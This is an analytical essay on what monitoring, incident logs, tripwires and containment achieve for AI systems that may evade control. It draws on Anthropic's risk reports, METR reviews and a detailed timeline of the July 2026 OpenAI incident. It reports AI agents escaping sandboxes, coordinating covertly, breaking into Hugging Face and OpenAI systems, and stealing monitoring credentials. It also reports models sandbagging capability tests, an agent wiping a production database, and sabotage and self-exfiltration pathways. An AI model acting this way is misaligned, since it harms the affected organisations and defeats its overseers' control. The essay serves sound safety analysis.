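# The safety value of monitoring AI systems that can no longer be reliably controlled

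## When an AI system counts as no longer reliably controlled

People reliably control an AI system when they can direct it, change it and shut it down, and can count on still being able to do so in the future. This is rarely in doubt for a chatbot that only writes text. But companies now also run general-purpose AI systems as agents that write and execute code, browse the web, send email and buy things, often for hours without a person reading each step. An agent can do damage before anyone checks its work, and a capable one may find ways around the limits its developers set. Researchers disagree about where loss of control begins.

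In engineering, control usually means keeping a running system doing what its operators want despite disturbances, often through a loop in which somebody observes the system and corrects it. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, uses the word in the same sense.

### Four measures, and what they guard against

Monitoring means checking what an AI system does, writes or computes for signs of harmful behaviour. A company with a customer-service chatbot may run every reply through a classifier for unsafe text before the customer sees it. Other monitors check incoming requests, the chain of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers) or the activity inside the model.

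An incident log is a lasting record of a system's actions and surroundings that someone can later use to reconstruct events. An aircraft's flight recorder is one example. For a coding agent, the log might list every command it ran, so that an engineer can find the one that emptied a folder. Logs and monitors often use the same data, but a monitor is only useful if someone or something reads its output in time, while a log is still useful after the incident.

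A tripwire is a condition, fixed in advance, that triggers a set response. Banks use one when they block a card after the third wrong PIN. The equivalent for an agent might be a rule that halts it the first time it tries to open a file of passwords.

Containment limits the system's access to networks, credentials, computing power and its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), much as a hotel key card opens only one bedroom and the gym. Developers commonly use a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that restricts what code a model can run and what it can affect outside the sandbox. Containment is the only one of the four that can prevent harm when nobody has noticed a problem.

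Much of the worry behind these measures is about misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two laboratory examples. In one, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In the other, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

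Systems can also break. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, call this "pure malfunction". In their example, the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 responded to a question about one very rare string of letters by explaining the word "distribute". This is harmless in a chatbot, but a similar malfunction in an agent that runs part of a power grid could cause serious harm.

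### Control fails by degrees

Two of the most widely used definitions of loss of control differ on whether it already occurs today. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers any agent that ignores an instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more narrowly, requiring that a system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

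Stix and colleagues tried to resolve this by looking at scenarios instead of definitions. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They then used these to build a taxonomy with three grades, based on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way). To interrupt the harm, people must stop both the system and any process it has already started.

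In the mildest category, deviation, the system departs from what people wanted and does some damage, but people can stop it at little or no cost. In one case, a coding agent wiped an entire production database although its instructions forbade any changes. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control in the strict sense, though they say some deviations may be early warnings of it.

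Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. In "CyberChain Reaction", one of the scenarios by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports barely function. People eventually take the affected machines offline, but the system resists removal and recovery is slow.

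Strict loss of control is permanent and affects everyone, with human extinction as the central case. Stix and colleagues mention another catastrophe on this scale, a nuclear winter that causes a prolonged collapse of agriculture. So if an AI system escalated a conflict until a few countries bombed each other, the loss of control would be bounded, but it would become strict if the war caused such a winter.

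The lower boundary has a number attached. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjust for inflation to about $1.4 billion. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall between the two and four above. To plot them, the researchers use a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

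score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

In this formula, $550 trillion is the cost assigned to the top of the scale. The $1.4 billion boundary scores about 62, and the cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71. Each increase of about 6.8 points means ten times the cost. The exact positions matter little, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's shorter summary of the same work, explicitly describes the boundaries as approximate.

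A bigger problem with the method is that Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show a case that is high on one and low on the other. For example, a copy of an AI system might run unnoticed on a stranger's server and have cost nobody anything so far. Its severity is close to zero, so it is not bounded loss of control. But it may be very hard to remove, so it is not a deviation either. The researchers list such mismatched cases as a subject for future work, but they are central to monitoring because detection helps most before the damage occurs.

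The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, and its report *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels for tracking it. At level 0, nobody has observed any warning signs. At level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and at level 2, isolated incidents occur in deployed products. At level 5, the control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work. Stix and colleagues also describe a gradual problem, in which it may be hard to say when control was lost.

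### Three situations that are easy to confuse

Those scales grade events and warning signs. Someone deciding whether to keep a system running also needs to know the state of the safeguards, and "we can't be sure we control it" can describe three different states.

*Developers cannot prove that the safeguards hold.* The safeguards may work, but the developers lack the evidence for a control safety case, a structured argument that the system could not cause unacceptable harm even if it tried to defeat its safeguards. Judging by the evidence in the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, this is normal for the most advanced systems. Engineers can put numerical limits on the chance that a jet engine or a nuclear reactor fails, but the corresponding methods for AI cannot yet support strong assurances about how frontier models will behave. Monitors are also imperfect and vulnerable to deliberate attack.

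*Developers know that the system can get past some of the safeguards.* Either it has already done so or a test has shown that it can. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such a case from July 2026, in which models under evaluation got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into another company's systems. A known flaw in one safeguard invalidates any safety argument that relied on that safeguard and should lower confidence in others built on the same assumptions, but it does not mean that every other safeguard is flawed.

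*The system already runs outside anyone's control.* The clearest example would be a copy of a model running on machines that neither its developer nor anyone else with authority over it can find or shut down. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems at the time were not capable of this. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they failed at long tasks, although in one laboratory study a model did copy what researchers had presented as its own weights to new servers. That judgement is now dated, because five months later the OpenAI agents kept up an intrusion for days.

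The four measures fare very differently across these situations.

| Measure | Safeguards unproven | Some safeguards beaten | System outside anyone's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Works, but nobody knows how much it misses | Works where the system can neither disable nor deceive it | The developer's monitors see nothing; cloud companies and victims may still notice activity |
| Incident log | Works | Works if the system cannot alter or delete the record | Preserves what happened up to the escape |
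| Tripwire | Works if the chosen condition is the right one | Works if the system can avoid neither the trigger nor the response | Cannot stop the escaped copy, but can stop copies still in the developer's hands |
| Containment | Works, with unknown gaps | The unbroken barriers still work | Gone for the escaped copy; outsiders may still cut off its servers or money |

Nearly everything in the last column depends on other people and on emergency action prepared beforehand. The middle column has many conditions, all about what the system can do. For example, a log on a machine the system can write to is very useful if the system lacks the skill to edit the log, but of little use otherwise.

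The columns also describe the facts, which the developer may not know. A company can believe that its safeguards are merely unproven when a model has already found a way past them. If its monitoring is weak, the company can't tell the two cases apart.

### Capability and intention

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. Focusing on propensity alone can make precautions seem unnecessary for a system that has never tried to evade oversight.

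On one view, an AI system no longer counts as reliably controlled once it can evade its safeguards unnoticed, even if it has always behaved well. At that point there is no bounded-harm guarantee, which is a justified upper limit on harm that holds even if the system acts as an adversary. Because the limit must hold in that case, it has to be based on what the system can do.

Good behaviour is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that a system is misaligned. An aligned system always passes a certain behavioural test, and a misaligned one passes with probability q. After a pass, the probability of misalignment is

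pq / (pq + 1 − p)

Let p be 10%. If the test is good and a misaligned system passes only 20% of the time, a pass brings the probability down to about 2%. If a misaligned system can usually spot the test and behave itself, so that q is 90%, a pass only brings it down to about 9%. The developer has learned almost nothing. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any p.)

Capability tests have a related flaw. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on the tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their deployment. A low score is therefore limited evidence that a system lacks a capability. Getting past a barrier once proves that a system can do so, but no period without incidents, however long, proves that it never will.

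Serious harm does not require hostile aims either. The agents in the OpenAI incident were mainly trying to pass their assigned tasks. People can also instruct a system to undermine control, and a system can malfunction without pursuing any aim. Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a condition in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability, access and permissions to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it. By this standard, developers may no longer reliably control a system even if it has behaved well so far.

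Stix and colleagues then argue that loss of control eventually becomes highly likely, since "every deployment is a roll of the dice". This is true only in a sense that may have little practical use. If each deployment independently has a probability r of setting off a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n deployments is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Over a thousand deployments, that chance is 63% if r is one in a thousand and 0.1% if r is one in a million. Both chances approach 100% if deployments continue forever and r never changes, but the difference between them matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do this decade.

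Intentions matter here because a system with no inclination to evade its overseers has a much smaller r than one looking for a chance to do so. The four measures may matter too, and they may also reduce the damage when something goes wrong. None of this requires a guarantee that the safeguards would withstand a determined adversary.

When nobody can show that an AI system would be unable to defeat monitoring, incident logs, tripwires and containment, the value of these measures depends partly on how much risk each one removes, and under what assumptions. Whether the remaining risk is low enough to justify running the system is a separate question, because a measure can remove a lot of risk and still leave too much.

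## A bound on harm and an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring oil companies to write a safety case before running a platform in its waters. Because a safety case covers only the stated setting, a good case for running a coding agent on a sealed test server doesn't support running the same agent on a hospital's live network.

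Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments by what they rest on. In an inability argument, the developer shows that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even with nothing in its way. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause one and shows that it will behave as intended anyway. A control safety case assumes neither weakness nor good intentions. Its claim is that the safeguards keep the probability of unacceptable harm below a stated limit, however hard the system tries. (Clymer and colleagues also describe arguments that rely on advice from AI systems that have earned trust.)

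Inability arguments fail as models improve. Trustworthiness arguments require knowledge of a system's aims, and behavioural tests are poor evidence of those aims once models can recognise a test. A control argument does not require this knowledge, so it appeals to developers of capable models whose aims cannot be determined, but it does require safeguards that can withstand the system's best attack.

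### The best attempt, not the average one

Suppose a system could cause a catastrophe in 100 ways. Safeguards reduce the chance of success to 0.1% for 99 of them, but an oversight leaves the other with a 60% chance. A system that stumbles into one of the 100 at random succeeds about 0.7% of the time, while a system that looks for the weak spot and finds it succeeds 60% of the time.

If P(s) is the probability that strategy s ends in catastrophe, a control safety case has to show that

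max P(s) ≤ ε

where the maximum covers every strategy within the system's reach and ε is the stated limit. An average over strategies would only do if the developer knew how the system chooses among them, and that comes down to knowing its aims.

Ordinary testing measures something closer to the average. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 clean runs suggest a rate below one in a thousand. But the rule assumes that every run carries the same risk, which isn't true of a system that waits for a good opportunity.

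One can object that this standard is too harsh, because most systems aren't hostile and none is a perfect attacker. The phrase "within the system's reach" partly answers this, since the safeguards on a weak system only have to stop what a weak system could attempt. Developers estimate that reach by having skilled people or other models attack the safeguards. The estimate is reliable only while the testers' best attempt is at least as good as the system's own. If a new model is better than the testers at finding flaws, or hides its skill during tests, the argument fails even though the safeguards haven't changed.

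### When the bound fails

For deliberate harm, the probability of catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

If the second factor is at most 1%, the product is at most 1% whatever the first factor is. The control argument therefore allowed the developer to avoid estimating how likely the system is to try to cause harm, but they need that estimate if they no longer have a bounded-harm guarantee.

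In a hypothetical case, a developer has shown that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is at most 1%. Then a model gets past a safeguard that the 1% bound depended on, and experts now put the risk between 5% and 40%. The developer adds monitoring that reduces the risk by a third.

| | If the risk was 5% | If the risk was 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after monitoring | 3.3% | 26.7% |
| Risk removed, in percentage points | 1.7 | 13.3 |
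| Total cut needed to get back to 1% | 80% | 97.5% |

To compare this with the cost of monitoring, one can use expected harm, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. If the catastrophe would cost £100 billion, monitoring reduces expected harm by between £1.7 billion and £13.3 billion a year, so it is very probably worth buying. This reduction is the residual value of the monitoring, meaning the value it still has without any guarantee.

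Yet even the most favourable figure in the table is more than three times the old limit. The 1% came from an argument that was supposed to hold against an adversary, while the range from 5% to 40% is expert opinion, so the true figure could be below 5% or above 40%.

The estimate that monitoring removes a third of the risk is also shaky, because a system capable enough to make the risk 40% may also be good at evading monitors. If monitoring removes half the risk at the low end of the range but only a tenth at the high end, the range becomes 2.5% to 36%.

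### Worth buying, but not a licence to operate

British safety law deals separately with whether a precaution is worth having and whether the activity may go ahead. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove.

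The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, combines this test with an upper limit. A risk above the limit is intolerable, and except in extraordinary circumstances the activity may not go ahead, whatever its benefits and however much the operator has done to reduce the risk. In guidance from 2001, the regulator put the limit at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for a single accident that kills 50 or more people.

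Suppose each worker in a factory has a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a given year, and a cheap guard rail would halve that risk. The rail is worth buying, but the factory still can't open, because the remaining risk of 1 in 200 is five times the limit of 1 in 1,000.

The AI developer in the example is in the same position. If a catastrophe would kill at least 50 people, even the lowest estimate of the risk after monitoring, 3.3%, is about 170 times the limit for such accidents. The monitoring may be excellent value, but that doesn't affect whether the company may run the system. Under the same rule, a developer whose risk is already below the limit must still install monitoring if it would remove some of the remaining risk at a reasonable price.

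The rule is hard to apply to AI because nobody can yet quantify AI failures the way engineers quantify jet engine failures. Honest estimates can easily fall on both sides of whatever limit a regulator might choose.

### How Anthropic estimated its risk

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one of the most detailed attempts at such an estimate. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages and covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an unreleased model that was slightly more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic's staff used heavily.

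In the part on misalignment, Anthropic considers a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. It lists eight pathways:

- holding back effort across safety research
- sabotaging particular pieces of that research
- planting flaws in code for the benefit of later models
- corrupting the training data of later models
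- copying its own weights out of the company and operating independently
- running unauthorised inside the company for a long time
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

The harm is often indirect, so it is hard to quantify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) roughly estimated that if sabotage raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, say from 2% to 3%, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe risk itself.

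The August estimate adds up risk from different kinds of misalignment. Some misalignment is known. Some may be unknown and severe, and Anthropic divides this by how widely it appears. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of inputs and would probably show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears so rarely that tests could plausibly miss it. For each kind, the risk is

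probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic's ratings are roughly these:

| Misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low when combined with the harm | Low when combined with the probability | Low |

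Anthropic separately assesses two other risks, harm through a pathway not on the list and misalignment that somebody deliberately built in, and judges both to be low.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition, and doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also points out that "low" and "very low" have no strict definition here. He objects to the list of pathways because when a company lists eight threats and explains why each is under control, that is weak evidence about a threat nobody thought of.

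### The claim that holds up the others

Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence that overseers notice. In its tests, the models reasoned poorly when they didn't write their reasoning down, and they were bad at disguising what they did. But a model that was good at concealment might also have concealed that skill in the tests. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of the report and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the central claim did.

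The dependence affects the arithmetic, because the terms of the formula don't fail separately. Put catastrophe at 100 units of harm. Suppose the probability of pervasive misalignment is 1% and safeguards would fail to prevent half the harm. The risk is then 0.5 units. If the models do have strong covert capabilities, clean tests count for less and monitors catch less, so both figures get worse together. With 5% and 90%, the risk is 4.5 units. A developer who gives that second picture only a 10% chance should put the overall risk at 0.9 units, nearly double the first figure. (These numbers are invented, not Anthropic's.)

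Monitoring comes in through an argument with four links. It concerns reversible harm from the company's own use of its models, leaving aside broad underperformance on research:

1. A model that took harmful actions would probably try more than once.
2. Many of those attempts would take place where Anthropic monitors.
3. Anthropic would probably detect at least one.
4. Having detected one, it would probably stop the harm.

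This structure is reasonable, since even a monitor that misses most attempts may catch one if there are many. But the uncertainty in each link compounds. If each of the four links has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain has a 66% chance of holding. At 95% per link, the chance is 81%.

The second and third links also have known gaps. Anthropic's automated monitors read only a sample of some kinds of traffic, and its researchers review about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of what goes unmonitored. Mowshowitz worries that because Anthropic already sees and tolerates minor misbehaviour, a dangerous attempt would have to look different from the usual kind before anyone reacted.

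The argument is weaker still for irreversible harm. Unlike a flaw in code, which engineers can remove even months later, a copy of a model's weights can't be recalled from a stranger's server, so catching a second attempt doesn't undo the harm if the first succeeded. Anthropic narrows the irreversible threats to two of its pathways, a model copying itself out of the company and a model running unauthorised inside it, and argues that it would probably notice and mitigate either.

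Anthropic says it is "likely" to mitigate both reversible and irreversible harm, but the support for the claim about irreversible harm is weaker. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and he rejects the suggestion that the damage would be limited if Model 2 did so. Anthropic (2025) drew a similar distinction in a pilot report on older models, finding strong reassurance against harm that would take long, reliable and hidden effort, but less against harm from a one-off action.

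Anthropic also says it is only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Even that may be too optimistic, because if misalignment had appeared across a broad range of inputs and still escaped notice, much of the company's oversight would already have failed. The August report's low estimate of risk depends heavily on the models not being misaligned in this way, so the report is not a control safety case.

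In February, Anthropic rated the risk from this kind of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In August it raised the rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise an estimate of expected harm, just as the 10% doubt raised the estimate in the example.

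### What a clean record is worth

Much of Anthropic's argument moves from "we have seen no sign of this" to "this is unlikely". That can be good reasoning, but it depends on whether a sign would have been detected. A silent smoke alarm is strong evidence that the kitchen isn't on fire if the alarm works, but no evidence if its battery is flat.

The formula for a passed test in the previous section, an application of Bayes' rule, also works for a clean record. Let p now be the probability, before looking at the record, that a system is dangerous, and d the probability that overseers would have noticed an incident by now if it were. A dangerous system then keeps a clean record with probability 1 − d, which takes the place of q. With p at 20%, the result depends almost entirely on d:

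| Chance that overseers would have noticed (d) | Probability of danger after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 18.4% |
| 0% | 20% |

Overseers learn of an incident only if the system does something harmful during the period and somebody spots it. If either is very unlikely, the clean record is almost no evidence that the system is safe. For example, a system that is waiting for more access before doing harm produces the same record as a harmless one.

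A clean record can also lower the overall estimate of risk without lowering the risk from covert systems. For example, the 20% might consist of a 15% chance that the system is dangerous and clumsy, which overseers would notice 95% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is dangerous and covert, which they would notice 5% of the time. After a period without incidents, the total probability of danger falls to about 6.4%, but the probability of covert danger rises slightly, to 5.6%. The total falls because overseers would probably have noticed a clumsy system. Anthropic therefore needs its claim about covert capabilities before the absence of incidents can be very reassuring.

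A developer can easily overestimate d, as Anthropic's own experience shows. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in a review that Mowshowitz says was prompted by the events at OpenAI. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR. The fourth case was in that set.

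That case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic's February report focused on. When Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" in that report, it didn't know the incident had happened. The absence of known incidents was therefore weaker evidence than it must have seemed at the time, though the incident was not a catastrophe and doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 could hide its actions.

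Anthropic later searched much more widely. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Finding known cases again is a useful but limited check, because it shows only that the search can detect the kinds of incidents Anthropic already knew to look for.

When Anthropic published the August report, it had not yet reviewed transcripts from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary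 use. Still, the estimate left out this evidence about one of the report's two main models.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has followed these estimates since the pilot, which it covered in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Opus 4.6 and doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because a model may detect that it is being tested.

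On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their review of the August report's misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

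This is close to what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. It attributes little of the low risk to monitoring, and it will stop holding as models become more capable. So two organisations can both call a risk "low" and still disagree about what would happen with the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, which amounts to doubting that d is large. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

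The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

METR had far more access for its review of another section, on the risk that AI speeds up research and development dangerously. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its conclusion in February mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had outgrown most of the relevant tests. By August, Anthropic had more evidence and reported that AI had not yet reached its early-warning threshold of doubling the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic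 risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

### Who decides when an estimate is good enough

Anthropic publishes these reports because it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risk. The policy used to assign models to safety levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic had committed not to release a model without them. In February 2026, version 3 replaced most of this with requirements to make a strong argument for safety and publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to hold back regardless of what competitors do. In the first report under the new policy, Anthropic judged its risks low and concluded that its continued work passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

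The company's main reason was competition. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the world may end up less safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later defended the change as necessary for flexibility when replying to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei also argues more broadly that a company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if its models are among the best. There is also a practical case for flexibility, because nobody knows in advance where all the danger lines will be.

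The new reports have been useful. Mowshowitz, who was sceptical at first, says the August report disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic had no obligation to publish. Outsiders can criticise the four-link argument only because Anthropic wrote it down.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the new policy doesn't bind the company as the old safety levels did. Anthropic had to follow those levels even when that became expensive, or admit that it hadn't. Now it decides what counts as a strong argument, and he argues that a company with enough at stake can always find one that convinces itself. He also complains that models don't have to pass a fixed check before release, and that the company no longer has to keep itself physically able to pause. Calvin makes the narrower criticism that Anthropic gave up its promise to slow down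 or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about the risk.

The upper limit in the British rule exists for this situation. An oil company writes its own safety case, but it is assessed by a regulator, which publishes its limits before anyone knows which platform will exceed them. Under version 3, Anthropic estimates the risk, judges the argument and decides whether the benefits are sufficient. Outside reviewers can disagree in public, as METR did, but they can't withhold permission.

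The argument from competition has merit, but it can justify almost any level of risk. Suppose five companies each impose a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, and if any one of them stopped, its customers would move to the other four and raise their risk by the same amount. Each company could truthfully say that stopping would achieve nothing, even though together they impose a risk of about 10% a year. Anthropic recognises this problem and says that its reports assess both the risk it adds and the risk there would be if every developer behaved as it does. Under the British approach, the limit applies to the second figure.

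## What alerts, logs and barriers did in the July 2026 OpenAI incident

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI began with a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an AI agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in parallel. It intended each to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but all of them could install software from a shared internal service.

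Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that the specified flaw is useless in 30–40% of them, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. The agents rarely gave up. About 95% of the agents involved in the incident ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found each other. They used the shared service as a message board, and hundreds later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions and clues about the scoring.

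### Three warnings before the break-in

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. All times in this section are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first request for help on the shared service | Nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw some of the messages and internet access |
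| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the shared service | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allowed to continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it crashed | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
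| 16–17 July | Were by now attacking OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in; OpenAI asked whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

The monitoring worked better on 27 June than the outcome suggests. A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network, and staff correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages through the shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run didn't need to stop.

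The next warning came by luck, when the agents sent so much traffic that the shared service crashed late on 4 July. Responders then discovered that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also happened to clear the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the board, although the team in May and the staff on 27 June had both seen it.

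Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The earliest new run that outside investigators later examined started at about 21:00, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

What one group at OpenAI learned didn't reach the people who made the next decision. This weakened the response to all three warnings, so their failures weren't independent. If each warning had had an independent, even chance of making OpenAI halt the runs until it understood the problem, all three would have failed only one time in eight. A more sensitive monitor might only have produced a fourth warning that OpenAI mishandled too.

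The repairs of 5 and 6 July lowered the risk by closing routes that the agents had been using. When OpenAI's leaders judged whether the remaining risk was low enough to resume, they did not know that agents had been cooperating for weeks. By then the sandbox could no longer guarantee that harm would stay bounded, because the agents had just taken over a service that its isolation depended on.

### Hugging Face noticed first

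The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. That afternoon they began running commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords but not erase the agents' copies of its code and data.

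Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to an AI system that searches the company's security data for unusual patterns. The company shut the agents out on 13 July, a little over two days after the break-in began. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

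OpenAI's monitoring did nothing to end that attack. Its decisive alert, about activity inside OpenAI, came at 12:03 on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and that response, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. If the alert had come a day later, it might have depended on a tool the agents could interfere with.

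OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server. Monitors had alerted each company to a problem, but the companies had to compare stored records to discover that they were investigating the same incident.

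After that, OpenAI responded much more forcefully. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym entirely and temporarily blocked all outgoing network traffic from its research sandboxes.

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the known workloads using that family of research models and locked down the models' weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it, and it also delayed training runs for its frontier models. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down another version of the research model that it had missed. These agents were pursuing a test score, but the same delay would be dangerous with a model trying to copy itself elsewhere.

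### What the logs could settle

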